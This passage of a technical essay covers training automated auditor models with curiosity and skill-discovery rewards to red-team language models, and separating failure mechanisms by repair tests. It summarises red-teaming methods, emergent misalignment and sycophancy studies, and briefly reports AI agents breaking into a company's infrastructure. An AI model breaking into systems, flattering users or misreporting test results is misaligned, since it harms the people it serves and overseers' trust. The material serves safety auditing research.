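# Skill discovery and curiosity methods for finding distinct failure mechanisms in AI models

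## Searching a model for failures nobody has listed

Unsupervised reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its exploration instead of giving it a task. Some methods reward the agent for encountering new situations, some for spreading its visits evenly over the situations it can reach, and some for developing behaviours that an observer can tell apart. Researchers built these methods for video games and simulated robots.

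People who audit AI models face a similar problem. A large language model accepts almost any text, so nobody can try every input, and testers can write tests only for failures they have thought of. An exploration objective might lead the search to inputs no tester had in mind. It is harder to know whether the search would find failures with different causes or the same failure in many wordings.

Most testing today starts from a list of suspected failures. Staff at Anthropic hypothesise a scenario, write it up as a simulated deployment and run it against their models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model simulates the conversation and surroundings of another. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing command-line agents, also describes Petri as a way to test hypotheses that researchers specify. The limits of this approach became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the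 infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the incident in simplified form and found that standard alignment tests did not measure most of the behaviours behind it. An auditing model could elicit those behaviours once somebody had described them, but anticipating them remains an open problem.

Some methods already search for failures without a predefined list. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one model invents tasks for another. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, filled both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters. GPT-4o sometimes failed at some of these tasks that were seemingly trivial. The clusters group tasks whose descriptions have similar embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together).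 The number of clusters therefore reflects the range of subjects, and is little guide to how many causes lie behind the failures.

### The audit as a reinforcement-learning problem

The target is the model being examined. Its weights normally stay frozen during the search, so a failure found early is still there at the end. The auditor is the person, program or other model that sends inputs to the target. A failure signal, such as a classifier, a judge model or a mechanical check, marks whether each response is a failure.

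In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had one language model write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, then used a classifier to detect offensive language in the replies. Before the question-writing model was trained for this task, it generated half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

Reinforcement learning is one way to train the auditor to do better. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) gives the standard account, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment then moves to a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards discounted. Training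 adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

In an audit the auditor is the agent, and the target is part of the environment. An action is a message, and a trajectory is a conversation or a session with tools. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the single-message case as follows. The auditor's policy π produces a prompt x, the target produces a response y, and R(y) scores how unwanted the response is. Training then maximises the expected value of

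R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL term measures how far the auditor has drifted from an ordinary language model π_ref, and β sets the weight of that penalty. Without the penalty the auditor can drift into gibberish.

Defining "state" takes more care in an audit than in a maze, because an exploration objective could measure the prompt, the response, the whole transcript, or an activation vector (the numbers inside the target as it processes an input). Only an auditor with access to the model's internals can read activations. The investigator agent in *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, has tools for both prompting a model and reading its activations. The choice of state determines what counts as new. For example, a question and its French translation differ greatly as text but may produce very similar activations.

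### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of possibilities. For states s with probabilities p(s), it is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

and the unit is the bit. Suppose an auditor's prompts fall into four kinds. If it sends each kind a quarter of the time, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four kinds. If it sends one kind 97% of the time and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits, even though all four kinds still turn up.

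Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Skill-discovery methods apply it to a policy that takes an extra input, a label z. Hold z at one value and the resulting behaviour is a skill, in the definition that Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, use. The mutual information between states and labels is

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

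that is, the uncertainty about the label before seeing the state, minus what remains afterwards. Take an auditor with two equally likely labels, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If label 1 always yields medical questions and label 2 always yields coding questions, the topic gives the label away and the mutual information is the full 1 bit. If each label yields its own topic 90% of the time and the other topic 10% of the time, the figure is about 0.53 bits. If both labels yield the same mixture, it is zero.

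An auditor would get the same full bit if its prompts opened with "Hello" under one label and "Hi" under the other, because the formula doesn't measure whether a difference is interesting.

### Why rewarding success alone narrows the search

Yuan introduces the trade-off between exploitation and exploration with the example of a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far or try the others in case one is better. An auditor rewarded only for eliciting failures has every reason to keep eliciting the same failure rather than look for new ones.

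In the 2022 DeepMind experiment, the auditor trained by reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty drew offensive replies from the chatbot more than 40% of the time, against 3.7% for the untrained version. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", in variants of asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The auditor therefore found many failures but gave a poor picture of the range of things wrong with the chatbot.

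Hong and colleagues trace the narrowing to the objective, which reinforces whatever has worked and contains no incentive to try anything else. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give the idea a mathematical form. They consider an idealised policy that picks outcome i with probability pᵢ, and define the advantage aᵢ as that outcome's reward minus the current average. Following the gradient of expected reward gives

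d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Each outcome's update is multiplied by its own probability, so a more probable outcome tends to increase its lead over a less probable one. Suppose prompt A has probability 0.3 and prompt B has probability 0.2. Both always elicit a failure, for a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.5, so both prompts have an advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so A's lead over B grows even though the two prompts are equally good.

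The effect occurs only if some inputs score lower than others. If all of them scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the exact equation would leave the probabilities unchanged. In an audit, the scores start out far from equal, because most inputs to a reasonably well-behaved target produce no failure. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing in a language-model auditor with a frozen target, so it isn't limited to idealised policies or to targets that learn to defend themselves.

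Making the auditor more random is only a limited remedy. Language models sample their output from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature flattens or sharpens that distribution. If an auditor gives three prompts probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, doubling the temperature over whole prompts changes these to roughly 70%, 22% and 7%, leaving their order the same. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that, in general, temperature only redistributes probability among outputs the model could already produce. Very high settings also raise the chance of nonsense. In experiments with several language models in conversation, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that diversity of meaning did not increase consistently with temperature, and it reports examples of fragmented text at a setting of 2.

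Adding randomness and rewarding novelty are two ways to make an auditor model's prompts more varied. Hong and colleagues compared them using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as both auditor and target. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 made the prompts more varied, but still much less varied than with a novelty reward at 0.7. A bonus for randomness in the policy's choices slightly increased diversity as measured by embeddings but did not increase diversity of wording. The novelty reward compares each prompt with earlier ones, so a repeated prompt gets a lower reward. Raising the temperature involves no such comparison, so a highly random auditor can keep drawing from the same small set of prompts. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but this difference between the methods does not depend on model size.

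Random exploration works especially poorly when a failure lies at the end of a long sequence. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses "dithering" to mean randomly perturbing the actions an agent would otherwise take. *Langevin DQN* (2020) analyzes a test problem in which a treasure lies N correct moves away, with two choices at each move. Until the agent first finds the treasure, it has nothing to learn from, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ᴺ whatever the exploration rate, or about one in a million for N = 20. An auditor faces a similar problem when a failure appears only after a particular series of messages. Language models have already learned a good deal about how conversations go, so their guesses should beat coin flips, but it is hard to say in advance by how much for a failure nobody has described.

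### Three families of objective

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, a benchmark for unsupervised reinforcement learning, sort many of the alternatives to dithering into three families. Novelty methods (which they call "knowledge-based") reward the agent for reaching states that it predicts badly or has rarely seen. State-entropy methods ("data-based") reward it for visiting states evenly. Mutual-information methods ("competence-based") give the policy a label and reward it when that label can be inferred from the states it reaches. All three use an intrinsic reward, which is computed from the exploration itself.

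Skill discovery and curiosity methods were originally meant to help an agent learn later tasks more quickly by having it first explore a video game or a simulated body with no task. *URLB* tests this with a simulated two-legged walker, a four-legged one and a robot arm. Each agent explores for up to 2 million steps on intrinsic reward alone, then has 100,000 steps to learn a task such as flipping over or reaching for a target, and is scored on how well it does that task. None of the eight methods tested solved the benchmark.

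*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) trains an auditor on randomly chosen behaviours so that it can later produce varied prompts for whichever behaviour a tester names. A search for unlisted failures uses the same methods, but the record of what the auditor reached matters much more than the trained auditor itself. This makes results from robotics an uncertain guide. A robot that never visited half its state space may still have learned enough to walk, but an auditor that never visited half the inputs has missed any failures there.

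### What has to hold

A failure mechanism is the cause, inside the target or the system around it, whose removal would stop the failure. An exploration objective can find distinct mechanisms only if the search reaches the inputs that trigger each one, the rewarded differences correspond to differences in cause, and the failure signal detects the resulting failures.

Even methods designed to explore may not reach the right inputs. Campos and colleagues analysed an agent learning N skills by mutual information and found that it could receive a reward of up to log N in familiar states (about 2.1 for eight skills, using natural logarithms) but received 0 in a state it had never seen. In their maze experiments, most skills settled in different parts of the first room. Adding the failure signal to the reward may not help much when failures are very rare, because the auditor then goes long stretches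 with no reward to learn from. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes this difficulty in training investigator models.

For text, the weakest part of these methods seems to be how well the differences they reward match different causes of failure. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *CoFiBreak* that similarity between prompt embeddings follows an attack's topic much more closely than its strategy. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that an auditor can satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a few strategies. Strategy doesn't identify the cause either, because it is a property of the input. Two strategies may exploit the same flaw, and one strategy may work on two targets for unrelated reasons.

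Recognizing unlisted failures is a separate difficulty, because somebody has to build the failure signal before knowing which failures will occur. A classifier for offensive language, for example, will not flag a polite reply that discloses a social security number. Perez and colleagues warned that flawed classifiers can miss whole failure modes, and suggested lowering the threshold for calling a response harmful, which would also produce more false alarms. A lower threshold helps catch failures the classifier scores as borderline, but not those it scores as harmless. When the same signal also supplies part of the auditor's reward, a failure the signal misses earns the auditor nothing, so training shifts the search towards the kinds of failure the signal already detects.

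## Deciding when two failures are distinct

An audit may end with thousands of transcripts in which the target did something wrong. The number of transcripts depends largely on how long the search ran. A developer who wants to fix the target needs to know how many separate problems it has, and there may be far fewer of those.

### Four levels of difference

Two failures can differ in their input, their output, the strategy that produced them or their cause, which is the failure mechanism. The input is whatever the auditor sent, including its wording, topic and language. The output is what the target did wrong, such as inventing a court case or insulting the user. The strategy is the technique by which the input produces the failure, such as asking the target to play a villain, or asserting something false and waiting for the target to agree.

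Suppose a chatbot tends to agree with whatever users claim. One user says that a dangerous dose of a drug is safe, another says that a contract has no penalty clause when it does, and the chatbot agrees with both. The topics differ, but the strategy is the same and the cause probably is too. Now suppose a third user asks for the right dose, and the chatbot gives the same dangerous number because it never learned the correct one. Making the chatbot less agreeable would not correct that answer.

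An auditor can compare inputs and outputs by reading transcripts, and can usually identify the strategy with some interpretation. The cause does not appear in the transcript, so the auditor must experiment on the target to find it.

### A test by intervention

Two failures share a mechanism if the same repair removes both. The repair might change the model's weights, alter the software around the model, or ablate (delete or neutralise) a component inside it. If failure i occurs at rate rᵢ before repair R and at rate rᵢ(R) afterwards, the share removed is

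dᵢ(R) = (rᵢ − rᵢ(R)) / rᵢ

The auditor designs the repair R to stop one failure and then measures d for a second. If d is close to 1 for both failures, they share a mechanism. If d is close to 1 for the first and close to 0 for the second, the second has a cause that R did not affect.

The result means little if the repair is too broad. Switching the target off removes every failure, and training it to refuse all requests removes most of them, but neither shows that the failures share a cause. A repair can also be too narrow, like a filter that blocks one exact prompt. A useful repair stops new examples of the failure it was designed for and leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged. It should also do better than a control, such as a random change of the same size to the same part of the model.

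If a repair removes only a third of the failure it was meant to stop, the survival of another failure is poor evidence that the two have separate causes. Even when repairs work well, the number of mechanisms an auditor counts depends on how broad each repair is. An auditor who repairs a whole tendency to agree will count fewer mechanisms than one who repairs agreement about facts and agreement about opinions separately. A developer can still use the count to see how many fixes the known failures need.

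### Crashes and bugs

Software testers faced this counting problem well before auditors of language models did. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a program to make it crash, and one bug can produce thousands of crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) defines a bug by its fix. Two inputs reveal the same bug if both crash the program before the fix and neither does afterwards, provided the fix is suitably minimal.

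Klees and colleagues applied the definition to an old version of cxxfilt, a utility that decodes the names compilers give to C++ functions. Two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, had produced 57,142 crashing inputs. Developers had since repaired most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 versions from the program's history and ran every input on each to see which change stopped which crash. A crash can disappear by luck while the bug remains, so they compiled the versions with extra memory checks. They also inspected the repairs by hand and split one batch of changes into five fixes. Nine bugs accounted for almost all the crashes.

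AFL counts a crash as "unique" if it passes through a step in the code that no earlier crash reached, or misses one that every earlier crash reached. Under this rule, the nine bugs produced 57,044 unique crashes, or more than 6,300 per bug. Stack hashing, which groups crashes by the function calls in progress when the program fails, produced only 595 groups, or 66 per bug. But about 16% of the groups mixed crashes from different bugs, so a tester who kept one crash from each group could have missed a real bug. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, calls stack hashing one of the oldest and most widely used methods, and adds that its assumption that similar crashes come from similar bugs had apparently never been tested directly.

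One bug produced 31,103 of the crashing inputs, and another produced 2. Every run found the same three common bugs, and no run found more than five of the other six. AFLFast found many more unique crashes than AFL but only slightly more bugs, and the difference in bugs was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). An auditor scored on the number of different-looking failures could likewise improve its score without finding more causes.

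These ratios come from a single program and may not carry over to others, let alone to language models. Fuzzing researchers can also check their crash groups against developers' patches, as *FuzzerAid* (2022), a later grouping method, does. Auditors usually have to make the repairs themselves, and repairs to a neural network often work only in part.

### One cause with many surfaces

The best-studied case in language models is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which several of the same researchers trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

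In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of this effect. They reproduced it by training GPT-4o on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They compared the models before and after training using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few components from a very large set. Of 2.1 million components, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They added each to the activations of ordinary GPT-4o to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.

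The strongest component responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed such answers. Misbehaviours that looked quite different therefore depended at least partly on the same component.

Even here, there seems to be one dominant cause and several lesser ones, in proportions that depend on the training data. Adding the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts, whereas adding one of the other nine components, for sarcasm and satire, did produce factual errors. No badly trained model showed a pattern of misbehaviour that matched any single component. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar components across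 several models and training subjects, with features for sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay and jailbreaks all becoming more active. A rise in activity does not by itself establish that a component causes anything, so steering experiments are needed to test for causation.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and took the main directions in which its activations differed. Nadaf extracted these directions, the "persona subspace", before any harmful training. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout that training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. As a control, removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%.

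Ablating the subspace during training also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give, so Nadaf could not tell whether the ablation had removed a mechanism of misalignment or the model's general ability to represent a bad character. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The subspace seems necessary for the misalignment to form, but either other mechanisms sustain it later or the later ablation was weaker.

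In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present evidence against a single shared cause of emergent misalignment. They trained one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, and extracted from each the direction in its activations that separated misaligned from aligned answers. The medical model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model instead raised it to 15.28%.

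The failed transfer is good evidence against a universal repair, but weaker evidence about how many mechanisms the term "emergent misalignment" covers. The simplest reading is that it covers several, but the extracted directions may also reflect the format of the data. In a Qwen model, directions from medical advice and from unpopular aesthetic preferences, both in conversational form, had a cosine similarity of 0.80 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code and trained on that, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original medical direction.

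### One surface with several causes

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, divide confident factual errors by whether the model could have reached the right answer. Their test needs no access to the model's internals. They ask the question again in different words, with different instructions and at different sampling settings, without adding hints. If any version gets the right answer, the model could reach the knowledge, and they call the error a "semantic illusion". If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call it a "confabulation". If the model is never right but sometimes admits uncertainty, they put the case in a separate category.

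The division predicted which remedies would work. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, methods based on estimating uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. The methods saw only the original question, not the rewordings, so the definition alone doesn't explain these results. An earlier study, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), likewise found that better prompting helped much more with errors a model made despite having the relevant knowledge than with errors it made because it lacked that knowledge.

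The labels are provisional because one more rewording might produce the right answer and turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, though the reverse can't happen. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings gave reasonably stable labels. "Confabulation" may also cover more than one cause, since a fact could be missing from the model or present but inaccessible.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users, is another label that covers several causes. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise. For each behaviour, they found a direction in the model's activations and steered the model by adding or subtracting that direction. In Qwen3-30B, steering false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and changed neither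 of the other behaviours by more than about 1 point on average. The separation was less complete in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise shifted praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9.

A developer who reduced false agreement might therefore barely change the flattery. Agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims are even harder to tell apart from the model's outputs, because in both cases it just repeats the user's answer. Sycophancy includes more than these three behaviours, so the experiments establish only a minimum number of mechanisms.

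### Partly shared causes

Many pairs of failures fall between these cases. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless sports recommendations. They ranked each model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, by how far each head pushed the model towards misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three models.

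Replacing each model's own top five heads with the originals gave these results:

| Training subject | Misaligned before | After replacing the top five | After replacing five random heads | Share removed by the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 41% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 75% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 73% |

These results show at most that the models partly share a mechanism. The heads clearly matter, and the overlap between models is substantial. But more than half of the medical model's misalignment remained, so something else contributes to it. The test also used only nine prompts, and two of each model's five heads were not common to all three models.

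To separate such cases, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, borrow double dissociation from cognitive science. Two processes count as distinct if each can fail while the other still works. For an audit, this means running the intervention test in both directions, with one repair that stops failure A but not B and another that stops B but not A. Testing in only one direction can mislead because, if A depends on everything B depends on plus something extra, removing the extra part stops only A even though the two overlap heavily.

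Baez and colleagues compared factual sycophancy (giving in on a verifiable claim) with opinion sycophancy (adopting the user's view after first staying neutral). They trained a simple classifier to recognise factual sycophancy from activations, then tested it on opinion sycophancy. Its score fell from 0.98 to 0.91 in Gemma-3-12B-IT and from 0.91 to 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.5 is chance). Steering with a direction taken from one type worked about equally well on the other in Gemma, but had a much weaker effect in Llama. Two failures can share most of their mechanism in one model and little of it in another, so an auditor can't safely assume that failures grouped together in one model belong together in the next.

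### Where to measure difference

An exploration objective has to compute how different failures are thousands of times during a search, so it can't run a repair for each new prompt. It needs a quicker measure, and each candidate compares failures at a different level.

| Space | Level it mainly tracks | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt embedding | Input, especially topic | Counts one flaw many times because it appears in many subjects |
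| Response embedding | Output | Merges identical wrong answers that have different causes |
| Strategy label | Strategy | Splits one flaw that several techniques can exploit |
| Activations | A mixture of input, output and cause | Follows subject or format unless the auditor isolates the relevant part |

The first two methods would separate emergent misalignment failures that may share a cause. A suggestion to rob a bank and a piece of bad medical advice are very different as text, in both the questions and the answers, yet the toxic persona can contribute to both. Response embeddings would also make the opposite error by grouping the two kinds of hallucination together, since a wrong date looks the same whether or not the model could have recalled the right one. Strategy labels are closer to what a human tester would call a new finding, but somebody has to supply the list of strategies or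 trust a judge model to recognise them.

Activations look most promising because any cause inside the model must act through them, but they also reflect everything else the model is processing. Baez and colleagues found that in Gemma, the direction separating sycophantic from honest replies accounted for 0.1% of the variance in activations, while the largest remaining direction accounted for 46.6%. Grouping Gemma's activations by overall distance would therefore hardly separate sycophantic replies from honest ones. In Llama, the sycophancy direction accounted for 84.7%, so the same method might work well there.

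Trivial edits to the input can also change activations substantially. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions, which left their meaning largely intact. These additions produced between 31% and 64% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. A novelty reward computed on raw activations could therefore reward an auditor for adding random tokens to a familiar question.

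Whether two behaviours look distinct also depends on which layer is measured. In Qwen3-30B, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, and nearly unrelated by layer 25, at about 0.07. An auditor measuring an early layer would have merged the two behaviours, although they can be steered separately. But Vennemeyer and colleagues used labelled examples of both behaviours to choose layer 25, and a search for unlisted failures has no such examples. Until somebody finds a way to choose the layer without them, clusters of activations are best used to suggest groups for an intervention to test.

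### Defining failure before or after exploring

All these comparisons require failures to be identified first. Most automated searches do this with a classifier fixed in advance. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) object in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that if a developer can already detect a failure efficiently, filtering the model's outputs would deal with it, so a search adds little. They propose examining the model's behaviour first and defining failure afterwards.

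The "explore" step samples many outputs from the target model and represents each by the last layer's activations at its last token. K-means clustering then divides these points into a chosen number of groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. Equal numbers of outputs are taken from every group, so a small group of unusual outputs is represented as much as a large group of ordinary ones. In the "establish" step, people read this sample, decide which labels they need, and label the outputs to train a group of classifiers. In the "exploit" step, reinforcement learning trains an auditor to write prompts that produce the unwanted outputs. The auditor's reward combines the classifiers' score with a bonus for prompts whose embeddings in the target model are far from those of other prompts in the same batch.

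In their main experiment, Casper and colleagues looked for false statements from GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), a model from 2022. After reading its outputs, they decided that the labels "true" and "false" were not enough, so they added "neither" for opinions, vague claims and obscure facts. Human contractors labelled 20,000 of the model's statements, about 60% as true by common knowledge, 22% as false and 18% as neither.

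For comparison, they trained a second auditor against classifiers built from CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims. The share of outputs those classifiers labeled false rose from 61% to 95%, but the outputs were mostly toxic or violent text that made no factual claim, so the auditor had found a weakness in the failure signal. With the new classifiers, the share rose from 30% to 74%, and the outputs dealt with political subjects common in misinformation.

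The 74% is not independent evidence of success, because the classifiers that produced it also supplied the reward. Several of the printed examples are also too garbled to be clearly false. The contrast between the two sets of outputs is more convincing. Giving the classifiers a "neither" label seems to have removed an easy way to earn reward, and nobody would have known to add that label without reading the model's outputs.

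Without the diversity bonus, the auditor wrote exactly the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples. The bonus made the prompts vary, but in both runs they were still mainly about Republicans, Democrats, Obama and Russia. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some collapse remained. They also say that the method needs a lot of manual reading, that they tried only K-means for finding diverse outputs, and that they had not tested the method on a case where the user begins with no idea of what failure looks like. Their two experiments began with general targets, toxicity in one and falsehood in the other.

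K-means on last-layer activations is also limited as a way to count causes, because it groups outputs by whatever varies most, which need not be the cause. The GPT-3 experiment had to use embeddings from a separate text model because the target's activations weren't available. The resulting classifier detects only whether a statement is false, so it treats a missing fact and an easily corrected slip as the same failure. Exploring first can improve the definition of failure, but the mechanisms still have to be separated afterward.

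### Grouping, repairing and retesting

An auditor can do that work on a sample of the failures. The auditor confirms that each failure recurs, groups the failures by suspected cause, repairs one group, and then reruns all of them, including those outside the group. Failures that still occur go into the next round.

In an invented example, an auditor is testing an office assistant that can open documents. A search has found ten failures, and the auditor reruns each one 20 times with reworded prompts. The table shows how many runs fail, first with the original assistant and then with each of three repairs applied alone.

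| | Failure | Original | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misstates a dose printed at the end of a long leaflet | 18 | 1 | 18 | 17 |
| 2 | Overlooks a penalty clause at the end of a long contract | 17 | 0 | 16 | 17 |
| 3 | Reports a failed software test as passed after opening a long log | 19 | 1 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | Omits a nut warning at the end of a long recipe | 16 | 0 | 17 | 16 |
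| 5 | Confirms a wrong dose that the user suggests | 15 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| 6 | Agrees that a faulty function works | 14 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| 7 | Accepts the user's wrong tax deadline | 16 | 16 | 2 | 15 |
| 8 | Agrees that a long contract is safe despite a harmful clause at the end | 18 | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| 9 | Gives a wrong founding date for an obscure company | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | Praises a weak poem extravagantly | 17 | 17 | 16 | 1 |

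Sorting the failures by topic would give seven groups: medicine (1 and 5), contracts (2 and 8), software (3 and 6) and four failures on their own. The auditor notices that failures 1 to 4 and 8 all involve long documents, and suspects that the software passes only the opening pages to the model. Repair A makes the software pass more pages. It almost eliminates failures 1 to 4, even though they differ in subject and kind of output, and does nothing for 5, 6, 7, 9 or 10. Small changes, such as from 14 to 13 in 20 runs, could be due to chance.

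Failures 5, 6, 7 and 10 all look like sycophancy. Repair B removes a direction in the model's activations associated with agreeing to false claims. Failures 5, 6 and 7, the cases of false agreement, nearly disappear, but the model still praises the poem in failure 10. The auditor checks that removing a random direction has no similar effect. Repair C removes a direction for praise and stops only failure 10. False agreement and praise are therefore doubly dissociated.

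Repair A alone removes 44% of failure 8 and repair B alone removes almost none, but with both applied the failure drops to 1 run in 20. With B alone, the model never receives the harmful clause, so it has nothing to object to. With A alone, it receives the clause but often defers to the user anyway. Agreement therefore contributes to the failure, even though B alone has little effect. Testing one repair at a time can hide a cause that matters only after another is removed, so a partial result like this one is a reason to test the repairs together.

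None of the repairs fixes failure 9, so it has at least one other cause. The model never gives the right date under ten rewordings of the kind Kim and colleagues use, which suggests missing knowledge. Supplying the date in the prompt would correct the answer, but that repair covers one fact and would give no information about the model's errors on other companies. The ten failures thus come from at least four mechanisms, and the two failures in every same-topic pair from the original sorting have different causes.

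The retests should also vary the setting, because a repair can hide a failure without removing it. Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code and cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues later gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers again when told to format their replies as a Python string, which resembled the original training. In the invented case, the auditor might retest failure 6 in a code editor and find that the assistant still fails in 12 of 20 runs with repair B in place. Repair B would then have suppressed false agreement only in ordinary chat, and the auditor would need a better repair before deciding which failures share that cause.

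## Rewarding the auditor for novelty

Novelty rewards shrink with repetition, so an auditor that has found one failure has a reason to move on. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), which compares several such methods on Atari games, gives the general form. At each step t, the agent trains on

r_t = e_t + λ · i_t

where e_t is the reward from the task, i_t is the intrinsic reward and λ sets how much novelty counts. In an audit, e_t comes from the failure signal. The methods below differ in how they compute i_t.

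### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

i(s) = 1 / √N(s)

The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. This works in a small maze, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, notes that plain counts are not directly useful in large domains. An auditor rarely sends the same long prompt twice, so almost every prompt would have a count of one and earn the same bonus. One remedy is to convert each state into a short code and count the codes, but this helps only if similar states share a code.

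Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that also works for states the agent has never visited. They train a density model, which assigns each state a probability based on the states seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a state before the model sees it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model were a simple tally, with N visits to this state out of n in total, ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these equations for N gives the "pseudo-count":

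N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives a certain kind of prompt a probability of 2%, and one more example raises this to 3%. The pseudo-count is 1.94, so the model behaves as if it had seen about two such prompts. If the example raises the probability to only 2.02%, the pseudo-count is about 98.

A new state can have a high pseudo-count if the density model treats it as similar to familiar ones. The difficulty for an auditor is therefore getting the density model to treat prompts that expose the same flaw as similar. If it groups prompts by topic instead, an old flaw in a new subject will receive a high bonus.

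### Prediction error in learned features

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, reward an agent for reaching states it predicted badly. Their method has three parts:

1. A feature network φ turns each state into a list of numbers.
2. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive states, φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}), and guesses which action a_t led from one to the other. Training φ on this task encourages it to keep whatever the agent's actions affect and ignore the rest.
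3. A forward model takes φ(s_t) and a_t and predicts the features of the next state. Its prediction is φ̂(s_{t+1}).

The intrinsic reward is the forward model's error,
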